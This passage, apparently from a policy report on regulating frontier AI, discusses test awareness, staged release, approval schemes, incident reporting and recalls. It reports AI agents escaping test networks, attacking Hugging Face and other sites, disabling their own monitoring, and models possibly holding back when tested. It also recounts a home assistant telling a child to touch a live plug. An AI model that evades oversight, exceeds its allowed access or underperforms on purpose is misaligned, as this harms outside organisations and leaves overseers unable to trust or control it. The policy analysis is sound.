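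This makes some of OpenAI's other results hard to interpret. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. The improvement may be real, but greater awareness of being tested could account for some of it. A model can notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so signs of awareness do not prove the results wrong.

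Test awareness is less of a problem for evidence of capability. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the hardest of AISI's test networks, and that finding holds whether or not the model knew the network was a simulation. A failure is weaker evidence of inability than it was before models could recognise tests, because the model could have held back on purpose.

Regulators have faced similar cheating with other products. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. European regulators later added tests on the open road. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's deceptive software, but Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that a model might learn to cheat in training without anyone intending it. They suggest combining tests of behaviour with trials in realistic settings and research on the model's internal workings. These methods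 are still developing, and a more capable model may be better at recognising that a realistic trial is a test.

### Release in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. The developer usually keeps the model on its own computers so that it can limit how customers use, modify or copy it. Kolt calls this "structured access". Laboratories that make DNA to order place similar limits on their customers, because their service could help someone make a biological weapon.

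Anthropic used a staged release for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme so they could find and repair flaws in their software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

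The programme gave defenders about two months before the public could use a similar model. That is long enough to repair a website, but a hospital with old equipment may need years. The benefit is also uncertain, because defenders most needed Mythos for discovering flaws, and Epoch AI found its practical advantage there unclear. Organisations outside the programme benefited only if they used software that its members had repaired. Rivals also limit the head start. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos in hacking tests.

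A first stage can also be too small to reveal rare failures. The next table shows the chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that happens once in a million uses.

| Uses so far | Chance that the failure has appeared |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% |

Even a million uses by security specialists would provide little evidence of how a model responds to a lonely teenager or a determined criminal. Later stages therefore need to include new kinds of users as well as more of them. A separate problem is that the safeguards on Fable 5 can divert only the dangerous requests they detect, and an attacker may be able to split a dangerous job into parts that each look harmless.

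Staged release still has a major advantage over a single test. If the first thousand users discover something alarming, the developer can stop before millions more get access. This works only while the developer controls the model, since it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

No law required Anthropic to hold Mythos back. Giving companies access to a model to secure their own software probably counts as deployment under California's law, so the developer would have to publish a transparency report. It could also comply by publishing the report and releasing the model to everyone on the same day.

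### Limits by use

Stanovsky and colleagues think no test can establish that a model is safe, so they propose that regulators judge uses of AI instead, in two tiers. The first tier covers uses where a malfunction would be too serious to accept, such as medical devices and border control. A person would have to approve every decision in these uses, however well the system performed in tests. The second tier covers uses such as games and spam filters, where the public could decide whether to accept the risk. These products would carry warning labels, like those on cigarettes, describing the known ways they fail.

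This approach avoids having to assess each new model, and it lets public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable. It also works when a model's abilities are uncertain, as long as the regulator knows what people use the model for.

The first tier relies heavily on human approval, but human reviewers miss many errors and can make an accurate system's results worse. The rule that test performance makes no difference could also lead to deaths. Driverless cars would presumably belong in this tier, since a malfunction can kill. A regulator who required human approval of each decision would have to ban Waymo's taxis, despite their much lower rate of injury crashes.

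The second tier relies on warning labels, which can list only known failures and protect only people who can read and act on them. Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mock-up of a warning on a children's toy. They also describe a home assistant that told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny after she asked for a challenge. A warning might have helped her parents, but a child that age cannot weigh the risk of an electric shock as an adult smoker can weigh the risk of cancer. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that some studies question whether cigarette warnings work at all.

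General-purpose models are the hardest to fit into this scheme because one chatbot may help with both a game and a medical decision. Stanovsky and colleagues suggest a hierarchy of rules for products with several uses. That could work for a company selling a medical chatbot, but it would do little about a capability that is dangerous to outsiders whatever the intended use. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were supposed to be completing a test, and few regulators would have listed taking a test as a high-risk use.

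### Planning for rare disasters

Kolt is most concerned with much larger events of that kind, known as "black swans". The writer Nassim Taleb popularised the term for events that nobody expected, that have extreme effects, and that seem easy to explain afterwards. One of Kolt's examples is an attack that exploits a flaw in the AI systems controlling air traffic and sets off a war. Compensation could not repair the harm, so the case for prevention does not depend on knowing how likely such an attack is.

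Ordinary cost-benefit analysis depends on knowing how likely a disaster is. Suppose that releasing a model widely would bring $10 billion in benefits but could lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion. A staged release would bring $8 billion in benefits and limit the cost of a disaster to $100 billion. The wide release is better on average only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.22%, or one in 450. A regulator who cannot tell whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 10,000 therefore cannot use this calculation to choose between the two.

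Under the maximin principle, a regulator chooses the policy with the least bad worst outcome, which here is the staged release. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Kolt draws on, considers maximin a poor guide to most policy but useful when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown. Its weakness is that the regulator would still choose the staged release if the wide release normally brought $1 trillion in benefits. Kolt proposes a more moderate principle, that officials should give extra weight to the worst outcomes while remembering that regulation can also do harm, for example by delaying research that would make AI safer. He rejects the precautionary principle, in the sense of putting safety above everything else, because it ignores what society loses by going without a technology.

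His most practical advice is to use several safeguards that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If three independent safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, all three will fail together once in 1,000 times. If they share a weakness, they could all fail together one time in ten. Several of the tools used before release share a weakness, because a model that recognises tests could appear to be below a capability threshold, pass an outside evaluation and behave well during a closely watched first stage. Protecting computer networks, or limiting what an agent can reach, does not depend on detecting the model's abilities beforehand.

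Kolt also proposes that regulators experiment with their own methods. They could pay people to find dangerous flaws, compare the results with those of ordinary reporting rules, and plant flaws to see whether anyone finds them.

### Approval as for drugs

The strictest proposal is to forbid the release of an advanced model until a government agency approves it. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended to Congress an AI agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ezell examine what makes drug approval work before asking whether it would suit AI. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing and a veto, with the agency basing its decision on the tests it required. A drug company usually tests for basic toxicity in healthy people, then for safety and effectiveness in patients, and submits all the data to the FDA.

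The regulator's veto over new drugs makes companies test more than they otherwise would. It also gives them a lasting reason to cooperate, because most of their profits come from new drugs, each of which will need approval. AI developers depend on a stream of new products as well, so a veto might give them the same incentive.

Other conditions carry over less well. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, while developers and customers keep modifying AI models. Doctors know that many drugs can harm the liver and how to measure the damage, but nobody has a comparable list of what could go wrong with a general-purpose model. Unlike a rejected drug, which can sit safely on a shelf, a rejected model could still be stolen, or could do harm inside the company, as OpenAI's prototype did. An agency might therefore have to approve large training runs as well as releases.

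The first objection to such a system is its cost. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision, so large developers could absorb it more easily than small ones. An approval rule might therefore protect the leading companies from competition, although Carpenter and Ezell suspect that such regulation is also easier to enforce when there are few firms.

Delay is more serious for AI than for most products. At the rate METR measured in 2026, the length of software tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold a year. A model that spent a year under review would be far behind by the time anyone could use it. Network defenders would have to wait while attackers used models from countries that don't require review. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international coordination matters more for AI than for medicine.

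The strongest objection to government approval may be that it gives false assurance. Customers would reasonably take approval to mean that a model was safe, when the agency might know only that a series of tests had found no problems. Agencies can also lose interest after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study which found that, five years after a group of medicines was approved in 2008, drug companies had completed 26 of the 85 further trials they had promised.

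These objections count against copying the FDA today more than against approval in general. The FDA's powers developed over decades. A 1906 law let the federal government remove drugs from sale, review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove their drugs worked until 1962. Brookings, a think tank, describes California's law as a similar first step that requires transparency to collect evidence for later regulation. New York has begun to build its own expertise with a state research centre that will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

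Carpenter and Ezell recognize that moving gradually is dangerous because the first catastrophe may be one from which society cannot easily recover. An agency could reduce that danger by starting with a veto over a few specific capabilities. Hacking is the best candidate because testers can define a successful attack, observe it and repeat the test on the next model, much as doctors measure liver damage. The veto would not protect against dangers missing from the agency's list, but developers could no longer decide alone how to handle the listed ones.

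## Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal after release

If regulators can veto a release only over a few known dangers, people will discover the unknown ones in use. Regulators of aircraft, drugs and cars expect some faults to survive testing, and they learn from the accidents that follow. Someone reports a failure, an investigator finds the cause, the manufacturer corrects the product, and the authorities change the rule that allowed the fault. This process doesn't require anyone to predict the failure, so it suits AI systems whose abilities surprise their makers. But people have to complete it before the same fault does too much harm elsewhere.

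### Where the loop breaks

| Step | Who has to act | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Users, deployers, the developer's own monitors | The harm looks like ordinary bad luck |
| Report | Developer or deployer | They fear lawsuits, or the legal definition is narrow |
| Investigate | A body with access to logs and staff | The developer controls the evidence |
| Correct | Whoever controls the model | Nobody controls all the copies |
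| Change the rule | Agency or legislature | Lawmakers never see the reports, or see them too late |

Harm that is spread thinly may never be noticed. Suppose 10,000 patients a year suffer a certain drug reaction, and a popular model's bad advice adds 200 more. No single hospital would notice. The national total varies by about 100 a year through chance, so even complete records would barely show the increase. If doctors report only a tenth of cases, the model adds 20 to a total of about 1,000 that normally varies by about 30, so the increase can't be distinguished from chance.

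The speed of the loop matters because harm accumulates until someone corrects the fault:

total harm = uses per day × chance of harm per use × days until correction

Suppose a model is used ten million times a day and seriously injures someone once in every ten million uses. If people need 60 days to connect the injuries to the model, 15 to report them, 30 to investigate and 15 to correct the fault, 120 people are hurt. Cutting the reporting time to three days would spare 12 of them, while halving the detection time would spare 30. In this example, better monitoring would do more good than changing the reporting deadlines that legislators tend to argue about.

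Some harm is done before any report is due. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, less than the 72 hours New York will allow for a report.

### What developers must report

The EU, California and New York all require developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) set out the state requirements.

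| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after theft of a model's weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same events as in California |
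| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
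| Status in December 2026 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Both states also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines that depend on severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

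The EU has a second reporting duty, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or medicine. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents* explains that these reports go to national authorities. The EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules until at least December 2027, so this duty will probably produce little evidence before then. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office also receives some reports about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

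The state laws have two gaps. Every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but the fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. And if a thief copies a model's weights, the developer does not have to report the theft as such until somebody dies or is injured. By then the thief may have passed the model on to others. The whistleblower section of California's law uses a broader definition, which also covers thefts that lead to property damage.

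By the state's own reading, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet California's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that defines a catastrophic risk. The closest fit is the category for models that deceive their developer, since agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. To apply that category, the state would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

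California's reporting threshold is a poor basis for learning because it is so high that it mainly covers disasters. Small failures provide lessons with the least harm, and those lessons should help prevent disasters.

### What developers have reported so far

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. But a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that the company had filed no formal report on a second incident. Independent security researchers had revealed that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation about the flaw.

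Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third incident. Also in May, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly took control of a German website and used it as an improvised message board. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, took this to be a report about the website. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident. The Commission's spokesperson may have been referring to the Hugging Face report.

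The public learned of both May incidents about four months after they happened. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the AI Office had known in June that agents were escaping their tests, it could have asked how OpenAI was isolating them.

The legal position in Europe is still uncertain. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Hennis doubts that the takeover of the German website met the Act's definition, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working and the little-used site suffered no obvious serious damage.

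Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's case concerned a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), reported that the office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

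Much less is known about California. Developers and the public can report incidents through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has filed one. From January 2027, the state must publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year. New York's reports will also be exempt, and its first summary is due in 2028.

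### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much these arrangements can miss. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those 27 are among the 80, more than 50 were undisclosed.

The gap does not prove that OpenAI hid 50 serious accidents, because "loss of control" could mean that an agent broke into another company's database or that it briefly opened a forbidden web page. OpenAI may also have used a narrower definition in public than with investigators. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without details of the missing incidents, and a company that is allowed to choose its own definition can make its record look better or worse.

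The larger number emerged during an investigation by the Attorney General of California, who served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The subpoena produced little detail. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on this, and companies often have legitimate grounds to resist a broad subpoena. But an agency that can only read the reports a company chooses to send could not have pressed for more.

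All of these incidents happened during testing, before any customer was involved. California's law extends to internal use in principle. Its form includes a question about whether an incident arose from internal use of a model, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in such use. In Europe, legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to the summer's incidents. A developer could therefore lose control of its agents dozens of times and be legally required to report few or none of those incidents.

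A better definition of an incident would refer to what the model did instead of how much damage followed. For example, an agency could require developers to report whenever a model reaches an outside computer without permission or disables its own monitoring. Engineers can check the logs for both events without waiting to see whether anyone was hurt. This would produce more trivial reports, but the agency could accept a few lines about each near miss and ask for a full account only when the case looked serious.

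After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's annual review may not help, because it has to cover only the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York can act faster because its AI office may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, including information about what happened after an incident (New York State Legislature, 2026, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*).

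### What carries over from aviation

Aviation has one of the most successful systems for learning from accidents, and its best-known recent failure also involved software. In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused a program to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Within ten days the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That December the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

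Regulators then grounded the whole fleet. U.S. airlines could not fly the MAX again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software, and Congress tightened the rules for approving new aircraft a month later. These corrections came only after a second crash, even though everyone had noticed the first one at once and investigators had recovered its flight data.

Several features of aviation accident investigation would suit AI. Aircraft carry recorders that survive a crash, and developers could keep protected logs of what their agents do. Accident investigators have legal powers of their own, whereas METR's team needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Investigators also publish their findings, so airlines can learn from each other's accidents. California and New York keep their incident reports secret, which makes such learning harder for AI companies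 but probably encourages them to be frank.

Aviation handles the same conflict by treating accidents and near misses differently. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a NASA scheme, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports. The EU's Code of Practice includes part of this approach. Signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Hennis points out that they must consider near misses when they reassess risks. But the Code does not require them to report those near misses, so other developers don't learn from them.

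States could at least share with each other the reports they receive. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

The main difference between investigating aircraft accidents and AI incidents is how long the findings remain useful. An aircraft type flies for decades, so a year-long investigation can protect passengers long afterwards. An AI developer may replace a model several times in that year. Findings about the original model's quirks would then be out of date, but those about the developer's practices, such as how it seals a test network, should still apply.

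### Correcting, suspending and recalling a model

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can correct it by retraining it, adding a filter, cutting off a dangerous tool, closing the service to some customers, returning everyone to an earlier version or switching the model off. Each of these changes takes effect everywhere at once, which is faster than a car recall. An update still needs testing before release, because retraining can have unexpected side effects.

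Suspending a model harms people who depend on it. A hospital that uses the model to sort urgent cases may have no other way to keep up, so a regulator will hesitate to order a shutdown unless the hospital has a fallback. The developer also cannot undo what the model has already done, such as deleting a customer's files or sending a payment.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model and can fine it for refusing. California's law allows fines but not an order to withdraw a model. The attorney general has to ask a court for that kind of remedy under other laws, as he has done in the case against OpenAI.

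None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can download the file and run it on their own computers, and the developer has no list of the copies and no way to update them. Users can also remove the safeguards with a little further training.

A partial recall of model weights achieves much less than a partial recall of a physical product. If owners return 99% of a faulty car, about 99% of the danger is gone. If 10,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and 99% of them delete it, 100 people still have copies, and any of them can put it back online. Taking the file off the main sharing sites would still inconvenience casual users and warn honest businesses, but it would not stop a determined criminal.

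Published weights have advantages earlier in the loop. Independent researchers can study the model without the developer's permission, so they may find faults that its own staff missed or chose not to report. A hospital can also keep using a version it has tested, whatever happens to the company that made it. These benefits may well outweigh the loss of control for a model with modest abilities. If a model can attack well-defended networks, the developer should host it long enough to go through the loop several times before publishing the weights, because publication cannot be undone.

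### How much can wait for an accident?

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, would rely heavily on learning from harm. She distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they do not. European and American policy uses methods from risk management, but generative AI is changeable and enters workplaces and societies that are also hard to predict. Risk-management rules cannot prevent harms that nobody can identify beforehand, so she considers some harm inevitable. She favours rules for particular uses, compensation for victims, and insurance.

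The events of 2026 partly support her. People disagreed about the agents' motive even after the Hugging Face attack, and no regulator had a rule about agents that form a message board. But some precautions work against dangers nobody has identified. A properly sealed test network would have stopped the attack whatever the agents wanted. Her remedy also depends on insurers, who have trouble covering flaws that many customers share.

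Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position through a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and people are careful where mistakes have serious consequences. They cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Slow adoption would give people time to find and fix faults. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks, including unforeseen ones.

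One of Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples of why testing is not enough is a tool for predicting sepsis from the software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been using the doctors' own diagnosis. The problem became clear only when the tool was in real use. They also warn that drastic restrictions would themselves do damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

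Their argument is strongest for products that hospitals and businesses have to adopt before anyone can be hurt, and weaker for hacking, because attackers do not wait for organisations to reorganise. They also expect the risks to come mainly from deployment rather than development, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a prototype that nobody had adopted and that OpenAI never intended to release.

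Others, including Kolt, argue that some harms are too large or too fast to learn from. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". These opinions are informed, but the evidence for them is indirect because nothing of the kind has happened. The best evidence is how abruptly OpenAI's newer models began to beat AISI's hardest test network.

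Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act too soon, and may leave society exposed if they wait. They present California's law as a way to gather evidence while trusting companies to manage their own risks and letting the state check what they say. This principle of trust with verification comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It is reasonable for visible, limited harms, provided the state receives the evidence. For an irreversible disaster, the useful evidence has to come from near misses, which the law mostly leaves out.

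Some protections can work before anyone knows what caused a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading is thought to have been partly responsible. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically after a sharp fall, whatever its cause. A developer could similarly stop a whole test run as soon as any agent reaches an outside computer. Because agents have already disabled monitoring at OpenAI, the shutdown switch would have to run on equipment that they cannot reach.
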